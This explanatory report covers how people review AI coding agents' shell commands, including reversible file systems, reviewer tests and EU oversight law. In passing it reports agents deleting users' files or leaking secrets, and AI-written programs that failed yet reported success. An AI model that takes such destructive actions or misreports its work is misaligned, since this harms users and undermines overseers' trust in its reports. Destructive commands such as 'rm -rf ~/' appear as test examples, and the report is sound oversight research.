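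These were everyday actions in a simulation, where nobody could lose money or files. A developer may find it easier to write firm rules for shell commands, since some effects are almost never part of the job. Most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they already rule out access to sensitive data. Anyone who turns that into a deny rule no longer has to notice the request among 50 others.

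Yan suggests that software could also learn narrower rules from repeated answers. For instance, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, it could offer to stop asking about that recipient but keep asking about new ones. ConLeash is similar, but its participants chose the boundary at the first prompt.

Yan's results are also a reason to be cautious about the ratings in other studies. Participants in all three groups reported high levels of control, with no reliable difference between groups, although the group with rules let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person than the group that approved everything. People evidently can't tell from how a system feels whether it is protecting them, so the enthusiasm for ShellVis and ConLeash may be justified, but it doesn't show that either tool protects its users.

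### Making mistakes easier to undo

Making commands reversible helps if a reviewer is likely to approve some bad ones whatever the approval prompt looks like. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system called YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Until then, the agent sees the files with its changes, but the originals stay as they were. YoloFS also saves the state after individual commands, so the agent or the user can see what a command did and return to an earlier state. While the agent works, YoloFS asks for permission mainly when the agent tries to open sensitive files.

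With this arrangement, `rm -rf dist/` could run without a prompt, and the deletion would appear in a list of changes at the end. If `OUT` were empty in `rm -rf "$OUT"/*`, the list would show the user's documents among the deleted files. The reviewer could inspect a command's effects instead of predicting them from its text.

In the collection of 290 incident reports, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved data that the user couldn't recover, including 23% where all of it was gone. Another 29% took a lot of work to repair. Overwriting and deletion, which YoloFS can hold back, made up 83% of the cases with actual harm or a demonstrated attack. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets, which no file system can reverse, so protection against them depends on stopping the agent from reading the file.

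Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit the task, but YoloFS held them for the user's approval. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, and users had to respond less often with it.

The result for the 11 tasks mainly shows how well agents can correct themselves. The three remaining cases need a person and are likely to be the hardest, because the damage looks like part of the job. A user who gets a list of 400 changed files at the end of the day may accept them all at once. People who review finished work also miss a great deal, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with short pieces of code. A deleted home folder should be much easier to spot in a list than a subtle programming error, so such a list probably helps most with large accidents.

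YoloFS also protects only files. If an agent deletes rows from a database on another machine or stops a colleague's job, the effect is immediate.

### Training

Training is the obvious remedy for reviewers who can't read the commands, but none of the studies above taught people about risky commands and then measured their later decisions. In the closest study, by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more hidden mistakes after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. They received that feedback midway through a single session, and it concerned Python code. It may have taught them to expect mistakes more than to recognise them.

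Horowitz and Heer speculate that a safe place to experiment would help beginners learn the shell, since they could watch a deletion go wrong without losing anything, but all the participants in their study had at least a year's experience.

Their interviews also suggest that reviewers could forget what they learn in a one-off course. Participants' most common problem was not knowing or not remembering how to do things in the shell, and many blamed using it too rarely. One said that he constantly had to look up certain keywords even though he had written them many times. Recognising a dangerous option is probably easier than remembering how to write one, so reviewers may forget less than these script writers did. But someone who learns in January that `find` acts on its options from left to right may not see them in a dangerous order until November, and could have forgotten the rule by then.

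Relying on agents may also weaken reviewers' knowledge of shell commands, because developers who let an agent write them all get less practice but still have to judge them. Reading each command closely before approving it might keep that knowledge fresh, but most reviewers see far more harmless commands than dangerous ones. A reviewer who approves `find . -name "*.tmp" -delete` doesn't learn from it that `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"` would delete everything under the current directory.

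## What do existing tests say about a reviewer's competence?

An employer could use four kinds of measure to find out whether someone can review an agent's commands. In a self-rating, people rate their own ability. A knowledge question has a fixed correct answer. In a scenario task, people read about a situation and decide what to do. A planted command appears during their ordinary work, without warning.

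| Measure | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand shell commands?" | The person is confident |
| Knowledge question | "What does `-r` do in `rm -r`?" | The person knows that fact |
| Scenario task | A command, its folder and the user's request, with the question "Would you allow this?" | The person can judge such a case when asked to |
| Planted command | `rm -rf ~/` among routine prompts | The person caught that command while working |

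A developer could do well on the first three tests and still approve a risky command at the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. Reviewing planted commands is closest to the real job, but it doesn't show why a reviewer missed one. A wrong answer to a knowledge question at least identifies something to teach.

### How well people rate themselves

Self-ratings are quick, so teachers often use them to sort students. *Reinforcing Cybersecurity Hands-on Training With Adaptive Learning* (2022) describes a 90-minute class that began with a self-rating. Of 24 students, 21 rated their skill with basic Linux commands as medium or high, which the researchers counted as sufficient. A student who can easily list and copy files could honestly give that answer without knowing what `chmod 4755` does.

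The best available evidence on whether self-ratings match performance comes from studies of AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and critically judge AI systems. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and took an objective test. The pooled correlation between the two scores was 0.055 (95% interval -0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the scores rise together perfectly.

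In these studies, people's ratings of their own AI literacy barely predicted their test scores (correlation 0.055). If both scores follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating would also have the higher test score about 52 times in 100, or 55 times at the top of the interval. The interval includes zero, so there may be no relationship.

The estimate is fragile. All three studies come from one research programme, used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire and tested German-speaking adults. Their correlations were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The largest study has 77% of the weight in the estimate, but its reported p-value is 0.11, when a correlation of 0.05 among that many people should have a p-value of about 0.02. The correlation may have been calculated on only some of the participants. Without that study,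 the interval runs from -0.75 to 0.83, which excludes only very strong correlations.

Verí therefore concludes only that there is no basis for using self-ratings in place of test scores. A separate study of 288 teachers is consistent with this, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between different parts of a questionnaire and a test.

People may judge their shell skills more accurately than their AI literacy, because an incorrect command often produces an error message when they run it, but they get much less feedback when they review commands.

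Questions about habits may work better than questions about ability. The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, one of the questionnaires in Verí's review, has 13 items about habits such as verifying an AI system's answers. Its developers ran six studies with 1,341 people in total, and people with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, inspecting diffs was a better sign of careful approvals than calling oneself a careful reviewer.

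### What shell exams measure

Universities have tested command-line skill for years, mainly by having students use the command line. *Efficient and Playful Tools to Teach Unix to New Students* (2011) describes a 28-question exam in which students had to find files among hundreds of folders, redirect output and stop a running program. An expert could finish in 30 minutes, but most students needed more than the hour they were given, so the result depended on speed as well as skill.

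In *Evaluating Two Approaches to Assessing Student Progress in Cybersecurity Exercises*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2021) looked at how students reached their answers. They diagrammed each student's progress using the commands that 46 students typed, and most of the instructors who tried the diagrams could interpret them. A record like this can show habits that a final answer doesn't, such as whether someone runs `pwd` before deleting anything.

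A more recent exam also takes account of the damage a command can do. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, collected 1,200 answers from second-year computer engineering students, who had 90 minutes for 16 exercises. The course sorts commands into four levels by this rule:

L = max(C, O)

C is how much understanding the command requires, and O is how much it changes the system and how hard the change is to reverse. The level L is the higher of the two, so a command that is easy to understand can still rank high if its effects are serious. It is sensible for reviewers to judge commands by the same principle.

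The levels would mislead a reviewer because they are assigned to types of command, regardless of the target. `cat` is at level 1 because it only displays information, although `cat .env` can disclose passwords. Removing files is at level 2, where effects are supposed to be limited and mostly reversible, while `kill` is at level 4. But deleting a home directory with `rm -rf ~/` does far more harm than using `kill` to stop a test server. The levels were designed to organise a course, where it makes sense to teach file deletion before process management.

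Exams like these also test writing commands more than judging them. A student who can write `find . -name "*.tmp" -delete` may not notice the danger when an agent puts `-delete` before `-name`. Someone who can't remember the syntax might fail the exam but recognise a dangerous line on sight.

### Choosing the right command from four

Some questions in CyBashBench require only recognition. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) built this set of 200 very short terminal tasks to measure AI models, not people. Its six formats range from writing a whole command to choosing the right command or option from four.

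Each task should take a human expert between 1 and 30 seconds. Peters timed a subset by hand and estimated the rest. He is a software engineer, not a security specialist, and calls the work a rough research note. The times were meant to indicate how hard each task is for an AI model, so they aren't a standard for human reviewers.

A question in the multiple-choice format might look like this invented example:

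> Which command deletes the folder `build` and everything in it?
> A. `rm build`
> B. `rm -r build`
> C. `rmdir build`
> D. `cat build`

The answer is always B, whatever the machine. At an approval prompt, the reviewer sees only `rm -r build`, with no answer choices. Whether to allow it depends on the current folder, what `build` contains and what the user wanted. Such test questions cover only facts about the shell, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a reviewer can make this decision. Someone who knows nothing would also get a quarter of the questions right by guessing.

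Rewarding fast answers could encourage the wrong habit. Peters chose tasks so familiar to experts that they can respond almost automatically, and responding that way to an approval prompt is risky.

Knowledge questions are still useful for setting a minimum, since careful reading won't help someone who doesn't know what `>` does.

### Scenarios in a Navy robotics course

Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, compared knowledge questions with scenarios in a US Navy programme that trains people to operate and maintain robots. They began with an existing test of general AI knowledge, with questions such as which research field is a subfield of AI. After the first course they dropped 17 questions they considered outdated, obscure or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones.

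The revised test didn't detect what people had learned. The 13 trainees on the second course improved clearly on short quizzes about each unit, but their scores on the general test didn't rise significantly. They did worse on questions about handling data after the course than before. Bogart and colleagues think this was because trainees practised those skills on the course without much emphasis on the terminology.

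The second course ended with a competition, which five military intelligence specialists also entered. One part had multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one question, an AI model predicts failures in aircraft landing gear, but many of the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". Competitors had to recognise that inconsistent labels might prevent the model from learning useful patterns.

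The table shows how strongly each test correlated with three practical tasks in the competition.

| Practical task | Knowledge test | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's reasoning in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Collecting and organising images to train a model | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Labelling images so that a model recognises objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The scenario questions predicted two of the three tasks better than the knowledge test did, but only ten people had results for every measure. With so few people, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The task that the knowledge test predicted better is the written explanations according to the paper's text, but the image collection according to its table above.

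Scores on the two tests correlated strongly (0.74). Unlike the other test, the scenarios had a naval setting and required people to apply knowledge as well as remember it. Bogart and colleagues don't know which difference mattered and plan to investigate. The answer would affect whether web developers and database administrators who review commands could share one set of scenarios or would need separate ones.

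Even with better questions, scenarios would still be limited because the competitors knew that they were being tested and that each question contained a problem to solve. The gap between results in the browser game and with Anthropic's planted commands suggests how much that knowledge can help.

### The decisions that no test covers together

Verí also examined what existing measures cover. The review includes 24 publications and divides competent use of AI into four areas: knowledge and use, checking what AI systems claim, relying on them to the right degree, and controlling agents that can act. None of the measures tested the full set of decisions involved in supervising an agent. Verí lists seven:

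- giving the agent the narrowest permissions that the task needs
- noticing when new information has made an approved plan wrong
- keeping a good earlier state, and deciding whether to continue, narrow the task, go back, start again or refer the problem to someone else
- keeping the review independent of the reasoning that produced the work
- preventing agents that work in parallel from interfering with one another
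- looking for evidence that the work was done, instead of trusting the agent's report
- finishing with any failed or skipped checks in plain view

The list doesn't include predicting what a command will do. Someone could understand all seven items and still not see that `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` is dangerous when `OUT` is empty, so a test for command reviewers would need to cover more.

None of the instruments in Verí's comparison closely matches the task of a command reviewer. Of the 20 instruments or groups of instruments, 17 have no content on controlling agents. One of the other three is a questionnaire for university teachers with a single relevant item, about customising an agent. Another measures how whole teams of people and agents behave in a game. The third is the Navy assessment, in which people prepared data and diagnosed problems with AI models but didn't approve an agent's commands.

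One author made all these judgements, and no one else checked them. The search was also selective and ended on 17 August 2026, so it can't show that no suitable test exists. Verí treats the idea that the seven decisions form a single skill as a hypothesis.

*Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to develop a sound measure of a psychological trait or skill. After writing suitable questions, test developers have experts review them, try them on a pilot group, and examine whether the results are consistent, measure what was intended and are fair to different groups. For a test of command reviewers, the most important check would be whether people with high scores catch more of the dangerous commands they see at work.

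Graziotin and colleagues argued in 2020 that software engineering needed more studies of this kind. It is unclear whether anyone has since validated a test of how well individuals review code for security flaws. The experiments with hidden mistakes and sabotaged code counted what groups of developers missed, which does not reliably measure one person's ability.

*QuoteBench* (August 2026), some of the newest work on command-line skill, tests AI models on 56 Bash tasks that come in harmless and hazardous versions, for example with an ordinary file name and with one that starts with a dash. It runs the model's program and checks the resulting files. Depending on the set of runs, between 23.4% and 47.0% of the programs that failed still reported success to the shell. This is a good reason to test whether reviewers look for evidence that a job was done, as Verí proposes.

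### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires competent human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the design of the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce its text. The provider has to enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
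- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 mentions the overseer's competence only for systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. For these systems, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must normally confirm each identification before anyone acts on it.

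Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversight, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy Deployer Obligations 2026* notes.

Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duties of providers and users now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

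An ordinary coding agent isn't automatically high-risk. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, and helping a developer build a website isn't listed. A system can also be high-risk because of its connection to a regulated product.

Classification depends mostly on the provider's intended purpose, but how an organisation combines systems can also matter. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. The draft guidelines treat the combination as one system, so an agent that prepares applicants' data for a recruitment system could fall under the high-risk rules. Adding an approval prompt wouldn't change that, because human involvement has no effect on the classification, according to Arthur Cox's *EU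 AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*.

Article 4 is broader because it covers all AI systems, including coding agents. It used to require providers and the organisations that use their systems to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, partly to reduce the burden on smaller companies. A company could presumably meet this duty by offering a course, without checking whether the people who approve commands can read them.

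### Checklists or experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways in which an organisation could demonstrate that its oversight works. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that overseers have had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. A checklist is inexpensive, but it records what the organisation has provided rather than what the overseers can do, so a reviewer who approves every command could pass on all three points. It can also never be complete, because someone could always add another requirement, such as a limit on how long a person may review without a break.

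In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers count the errors they detect and how often they step in correctly. Planting commands for them to catch is one version of this method. Experiments provide evidence of actual performance, but they take time, money and people who know how to run them, and the results may not carry over to another setting.

It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the experiment. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. For coding agents, that could mean constant retesting, since updates are frequent and can change which commands a person sees. A catch rate measured in Manual mode may not apply to someone who uses auto mode.

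Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. In command review, the danger is a reviewer who clearly passes the checklist but can't reliably spot risky commands, and under this approach nobody would run the experiment that could reveal the problem.

Both methods also need agreement on what counts as a mistake. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. Verí notes that one international guide to human oversight of AI, ISO/IEC 42105, had reached its final draft by mid-August 2026.

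Shell commands are an easier case than fairness because nearly everyone would agree that accidentally deleting a user's home folder is a mistake. For a disputed case, such as the zsh settings file in the browser game, an examiner would have to specify what the file contains.

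## How could one test compare reviewers across operating systems?

No published test appears to compare reviewers across Linux, macOS and Windows, so this section describes a design for one. Nobody has tried it on reviewers, and the people and scores in its examples are invented. The design shows what an examiner would have to build and how much an employer could learn from one person's score.

### Forty-eight commands in pairs

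The test covers four effects that are possible on all three systems: deleting data, changing permissions, gaining administrator rights, and making a lasting change, such as installing a program that starts at every login. Each effect has a direct and an indirect command on each system, and each command has a harmful and a harmless version. This gives 48 items (4 effects × 3 systems × 2 kinds of command × 2 versions), with eight harmful and eight harmless items for each system.

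The two versions are identical except for one detail. Each item looks like an approval prompt and shows the command, the shell, the current folder and the user's request. The reviewer can open any file the command uses, then chooses "allow" or "block". The table gives one pair of versions for each operating system.

| System and effect | User's request | Harmless twin | Harmful twin |
|---|---|---|---|
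| Linux, deletion, direct | "Empty the build folder." | `rm -rf build/*` | `rm -rf build/ *` |
| macOS, lasting change, direct | "Keep a copy of this download so I can read it later." | `cp sync.plist ~/Documents/` | `cp sync.plist ~/Library/LaunchAgents/` |
| Windows, permissions, indirect | "Let everyone on this computer read the reports." | `.\share.ps1`, which contains `icacls C:\Reports /grant Everyone:R /T` | `.\share.ps1`, which contains `icacls C:\Reports /grant Everyone:F /T` |

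The Linux twins differ by one space. With the space, `rm` deletes `build` and then every ordinary file and folder in the project, including a week of uncommitted work. In the macOS pair, `sync.plist` describes a background program. macOS loads the files in `LaunchAgents` whenever the user logs in, so the harmful twin installs a program that nobody has examined. The Windows prompts are identical, so reviewers have to read the script to see whether it gives everyone read access (R) or full access (F), which includes the right to delete the reports.

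A reviewer who blocks every command containing `rm -rf` gets one Linux twin right and the other wrong, so the habit gives them no advantage. For indirect commands, the examiner can also record whether the reviewer opened the script. A reviewer who reads `Everyone:F` and still allows it probably doesn't know what `F` means. More lessons on `icacls` won't help a reviewer who never opens the file.

Reviewers shouldn't see twins close together, because comparing them would reveal the difference, and reviewers can't make that comparison at a real prompt. The examiner could put the twins in separate sessions and change the file names. Giving each reviewer only one twin from each pair would be safer, but it would halve the number of answers and make individual scores less precise.

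The design leaves out downloaded code, stopped processes and disclosure of secrets, because each extra effect adds 12 items. Disclosure would be the first effect to add, since players of the browser game missed it far more often than obvious destruction.

### Separating skill from caution

Suppose four of the 24 pairs prove faulty in trials, leaving 20 harmful and 20 harmless commands. Ines blocks 19 harmful commands and 17 harmless ones. Marek blocks 16 harmful commands and 2 harmless ones. Ines has the higher catch rate (95% against 80%), but she blocks so many harmless commands that an agent could get little done under her supervision.

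Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a formula for each:

```
d' = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]
```

H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of .50 becomes 0, and smaller proportions become negative.

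| Reviewer | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | .95 | .85 | 1.645 | 1.036 | 0.61 | −1.34 |
| Marek | .80 | .10 | 0.842 | −1.282 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Signal detection theory assumes that every command makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that the reviewer blocks it when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Harmful commands cause more suspicion on average, but some harmless ones look worse than some harmful ones. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the average suspicion for harmful commands and the average for harmless ones, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell the two apart. Bias, or c, shows where the threshold lies. In this test, a negative value means that the reviewer leans towards blocking, and a positive value means that they lean towards allowing.

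The same theory predicts that if the reviewers saw both twins together and had to pick the harmful one, Marek would be right about 93% of the time and Ines about 67%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A reviewer's catch rate can rise without a gain in skill. If Marek's employer warns him to be careful, he may lower his threshold for blocking commands. With d' still at 2.12 and c at −0.50, he would catch 94% of harmful commands and block 29% of harmless ones. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate doesn't solve the problem, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out. Marek's difference would fall from 70 to 65 percentage points, even though his ability to recognise danger hadn't changed.

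These measures also help interpret the earlier experiment with four approval interfaces, where both catches and false alarms rose as the prompt showed more. Calculated from the published rates, d' was 1.26 with the short description and 1.77 with the stated consequence, while c fell from 0.76 to 0.19. People who saw the fuller prompt were better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, but also much more inclined to block requests. The figures are rough because each pools the answers of 20 people, whose thresholds may have been very different.

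Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the cause is usually a change in bias, and remedies based on that finding would fail if the inspectors were instead losing sensitivity. A similar change in bias may explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. They may have become readier to approve everything while remaining just as able to recognise danger. Calculating d' for them would require knowing how often they blocked harmless prompts.

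The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve for both types of command and that the two curves are equally wide. The second assumption is doubtful here because harmful commands range from blatant to well hidden. If it is wrong, d' will change with the reviewer's caution even when skill stays the same. The examiner can't detect this problem from "allow" and "block" answers, but could do so by asking for ratings from 1 (certainly safe) to 6 (certainly dangerous) and working out the catch and false-alarm rates at each of the five possible thresholds. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths. An area of .5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

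Perfect scores need a small correction, since z(1) is infinite. For each type of command, one common method adds 0.5 to the number blocked and 1 to the total. Someone who catches all 20 harmful commands then has an H of 20.5/21, or .976. Its advocates apply the method to every reviewer, including those without a perfect score.

### From the test to a working day

Half the commands in the test are harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The next table applies Marek's rates to 30,000 commands, assuming either that one in three is dangerous, as in the browser game, or that one in 1,000 is.

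| | One in three dangerous | One in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands he blocks | 8,000 of 10,000 | 24 of 30 |
| Harmless commands he blocks | 2,000 of 20,000 | 2,997 of 29,970 |
| Share of his blocks that are justified | 80% | 0.8% |

Marek is equally skilled in both columns, but in the second, more than 99 of every 100 blocks are mistakes. He would soon become more willing to approve. If his sensitivity stayed at 2.12, the theory predicts these results when one command in 1,000 is dangerous:

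| Harmless commands he blocks | Dangerous commands he catches | Share of his blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 42% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 14% |

A reviewer who catches four out of five dangers during a test could therefore catch only one in six at work without becoming any less able to recognise them. The exact percentages depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where the theory is least certain.

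With only 20 harmless commands, the test also can't measure the low false-alarm rates that matter at work. Someone who blocks none of them might still block one in ten over a longer period. An examiner should therefore use d' to compare people's skill and not use H and F to predict their rates at work.

### How much one person's score can vary

Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command, so each could score only 0 or 100%. The result measures the group, because one tester's score could reflect a lucky block or a brief lapse in attention rather than how careful that person usually is.

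Measurement error is how much a person's score would vary if they could take equivalent tests many times without learning from them. AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint reference work by three American professional associations, treats it in this way. For a catch rate, a simple estimate of the standard error is:

```
standard error = √(H × (1 − H) / n)
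```

Here n is the number of harmful commands. The table shows the result for someone with a true catch rate of .80.

| Harmful commands | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | .40 |
| 8 (one system) | .14 |
| 20 (all systems, without the faulty pairs) | .09 |
| 100 | .04 |

Marek made 16 catches out of 20, so his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A colleague with 13 catches might be just as good. If the pass mark were 16, someone with a true rate of 80% would fail 37 times in 100, and someone with a true rate of 70% would pass 24 times in 100. The joint standards advise test developers to report the size of the error near any pass mark, because error there changes decisions.

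Sensitivity scores are uncertain too. Suero, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, points out that d' and c are estimates, and researchers need their variance to test hypotheses about them. By a standard approximation, Marek's d' of 2.12 has a standard error of about 0.5. The test could separate him from Ines, but not from a reviewer with a d' of 1.8.

The comparison across systems is the least precise part of the test because it uses at most eight harmful commands per system. If Marek catches seven on Linux and five on Windows, the gap could easily be due to chance. An employer who wants to know whether one person is weaker on Windows would need several times as many Windows items. Comparing the average scores of large groups would take fewer items per person.

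Planting commands during real work would take even longer. If an employer plants one in every 500 prompts so that reviewers don't come to expect them, 20 planted commands require 10,000 prompts, or about five months of work at 100 prompts a day. During that time, the reviewer may improve, change jobs, or start looking for planted commands after catching the first. Planted commands are therefore more practical for checking a team, while a set of prepared items is better for comparing individuals.

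### Is the Windows version harder?

A lower score on Windows may mean the reviewer knows less about Windows, or that the Windows items are harder. `Remove-Item old -Recurse -Force` spells out its options, so a beginner may understand it more easily than `rm -rf old`. But an `icacls` command that identifies the Everyone group only by its numeric ID is probably harder to judge than `chmod -R 777 shared`.

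Test developers face the same problem when they translate an exam into another language. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines, which cover work from preparing a test to documenting it. *Evaluating guidelines for test adaptations* (Sireci, Harter and Ehrlich, 2006) explains that such guidelines recommend both expert judgement and statistical checks. For the command test, people fluent in both systems would first confirm that the paired commands have equivalent effects and that the danger is equally hard to spot. The examiner would then look at how people answered.

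The statistical check tests for differential item functioning, which means that equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. If Linux users answer the Linux version of an item and Windows users answer the Windows version, the examiner has to compare the success rates of people with similar ability, because one group might be more skilled overall.

Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, describes a method that Swaminathan and Rogers introduced in 1990. It predicts a person's chance P of answering the item correctly from three increasingly detailed models:

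```
P = e^η / (1 + e^η)

Model 0:  η = β0 + β1·T
Model 1:  η = β0 + β1·T + β2·G
Model 2:  η = β0 + β1·T + β2·G + β3·(T × G)
```

T is the person's test score, and G is 0 for a Linux user and 1 for a Windows user. In Model 0, only ability matters. If Model 1 fits the answers clearly better, one version is harder at every level of ability. If Model 2 fits better than Model 1, the difference in difficulty depends on ability. For instance, option names written out in full might help weak reviewers, while strong ones get both versions right.

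The number β2 measures the difference. If β2 is −0.7, the Windows version halves the odds of a correct answer. A Linux user with an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1, so an equally able Windows user has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

An older method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts people into bands by score and compares the two groups within each band. It is simpler, but *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes that it isn't designed to find gaps that change with ability.

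Both methods depend on a fair measure of ability. Paek uses the total test score for T, but if every Windows item were harder, the Windows users' totals would fall too, which would hide the problem. The examiner could add commands that are the same on every system, such as `git push --force` or `DELETE FROM orders;`, and use the score on those instead. This is imperfect because someone can know Git well and understand little about file permissions.

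Many people would have to take the test. In simulations of a 41-item test, Paek counted how often the method detected an item that was harder for one group at every level of ability.

| People per group | Average gap of about 10 percentage points | Average gap of about 6 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 17% |
| 300 | 80% | 39% |
| 500 | 95% | 55% |

Comparing three operating systems with 300 people each would take 900 reviewers, nearly as many as Anthropic hired. Even then, the examiner would miss most of the smaller differences between systems. Testing 16 items at the usual 5% level would also flag about one by chance, even if none truly differed.

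A flagged item may still be fair. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* calls such a difference necessary but not sufficient for bias. If Windows permissions really are harder to read, an employer who needs a Windows reviewer should keep the difficult item, because the agent will propose commands like it. Someone comparing the general skill of Linux and Windows reviewers should replace the item or adjust the scores.

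### When the answer key is in dispute

Every test item needs a correct answer, but some commands don't have one until the examiner supplies more facts. In the browser game, 45.9% of players approved one such command, the disputed `cat ~/.zshrc`. According to scalex.dev, displaying the file is harmless if it holds no secrets, but agents still shouldn't read it directly because many developers store access keys there.

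An examiner can settle whether the command is harmful by writing two versions of the test item. In one, `.zshrc` contains only shortcuts, and in the other it also contains a key to a cloud service. The reviewer can open the file before deciding. Some careful reviewers would still block the command in the harmless version because they never let agents read settings files. The item should also state the employer's rule, since that disagreement is about policy.

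Other disputes will appear only when people try the items. Verí suggests asking specialists to rate the possible responses for safety, effectiveness and quality of evidence, and asking trial participants to think aloud. If a participant blocks a harmless command for a reason the examiner hadn't considered, the answer key may be wrong. In a test with 20 harmful commands, one error in the key for those commands changes a catch rate by five percentage points and may penalise the best-informed participants.

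The examiner could keep only items on which, say, nine out of ten specialists agree. That would make the scores easier to defend, but it would remove many commands whose danger depends on what the user wanted, and human reviewers should have their greatest advantage on those commands. Allowing a third answer, "find out more first", would keep some of them in the test. The examiner would score that answer separately, by whether the reviewer then asked for the deciding fact.

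Answer keys also go out of date. `cd dist && del *` produces an error in PowerShell 5.1 but deletes files in version 7, so each item needs a version number, and someone has to recheck its answer after updates.

### Errors that other answers can't offset

With an ordinary pass mark, a reviewer could approve the deletion of a home folder and still pass a 40-command test by getting the other 39 right. Verí describes a proposed scoring method in which a high score in one area can't make up for a failure in another, and certain serious errors mean failing the whole test. None of the studies in Verí's review compared this method with ordinary scoring.

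Suppose the examiner marks five of the harmful commands as grave, and a reviewer who approves any of them fails. A good reviewer with a 95% chance of catching each one would catch all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and so would fail 23% of the time. A weak reviewer with a 60% chance of catching each one would pass 8% of the time. Allowing one retake with new commands would raise the good reviewer's chance of passing to 95%, but it would also raise the weak reviewer's to 15%. With ten grave commands and no retake, the good reviewer would pass only 60% of the time.

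Ines would probably pass this part of the test, since she blocks almost everything. The examiner therefore also needs to limit false alarms, for example to four of the 20 harmless commands. Marek would stay within that limit, but Ines wouldn't.

A reviewer who catches every harmful command on Linux but only half of them on Windows may have a respectable total score, but their skill on Linux doesn't protect a Windows machine. The examiner could set a separate requirement for each system and certify people only for the ones they pass. With eight harmful commands per system, however, these decisions would be even less reliable than one based on the total score.

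No formula determines where to set pass marks. People just above and just below a pass mark are practically indistinguishable, and a stricter mark rejects more good reviewers as well as more weak ones. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, from the American testing organisation ETS, stresses that test users must validate pass marks and be prepared to change them if they don't serve their purpose. Validating a pass mark for command reviewers would mean planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the everyday work of people who passed and people who failed. If both groups approved them equally often, the pass mark would be useless.
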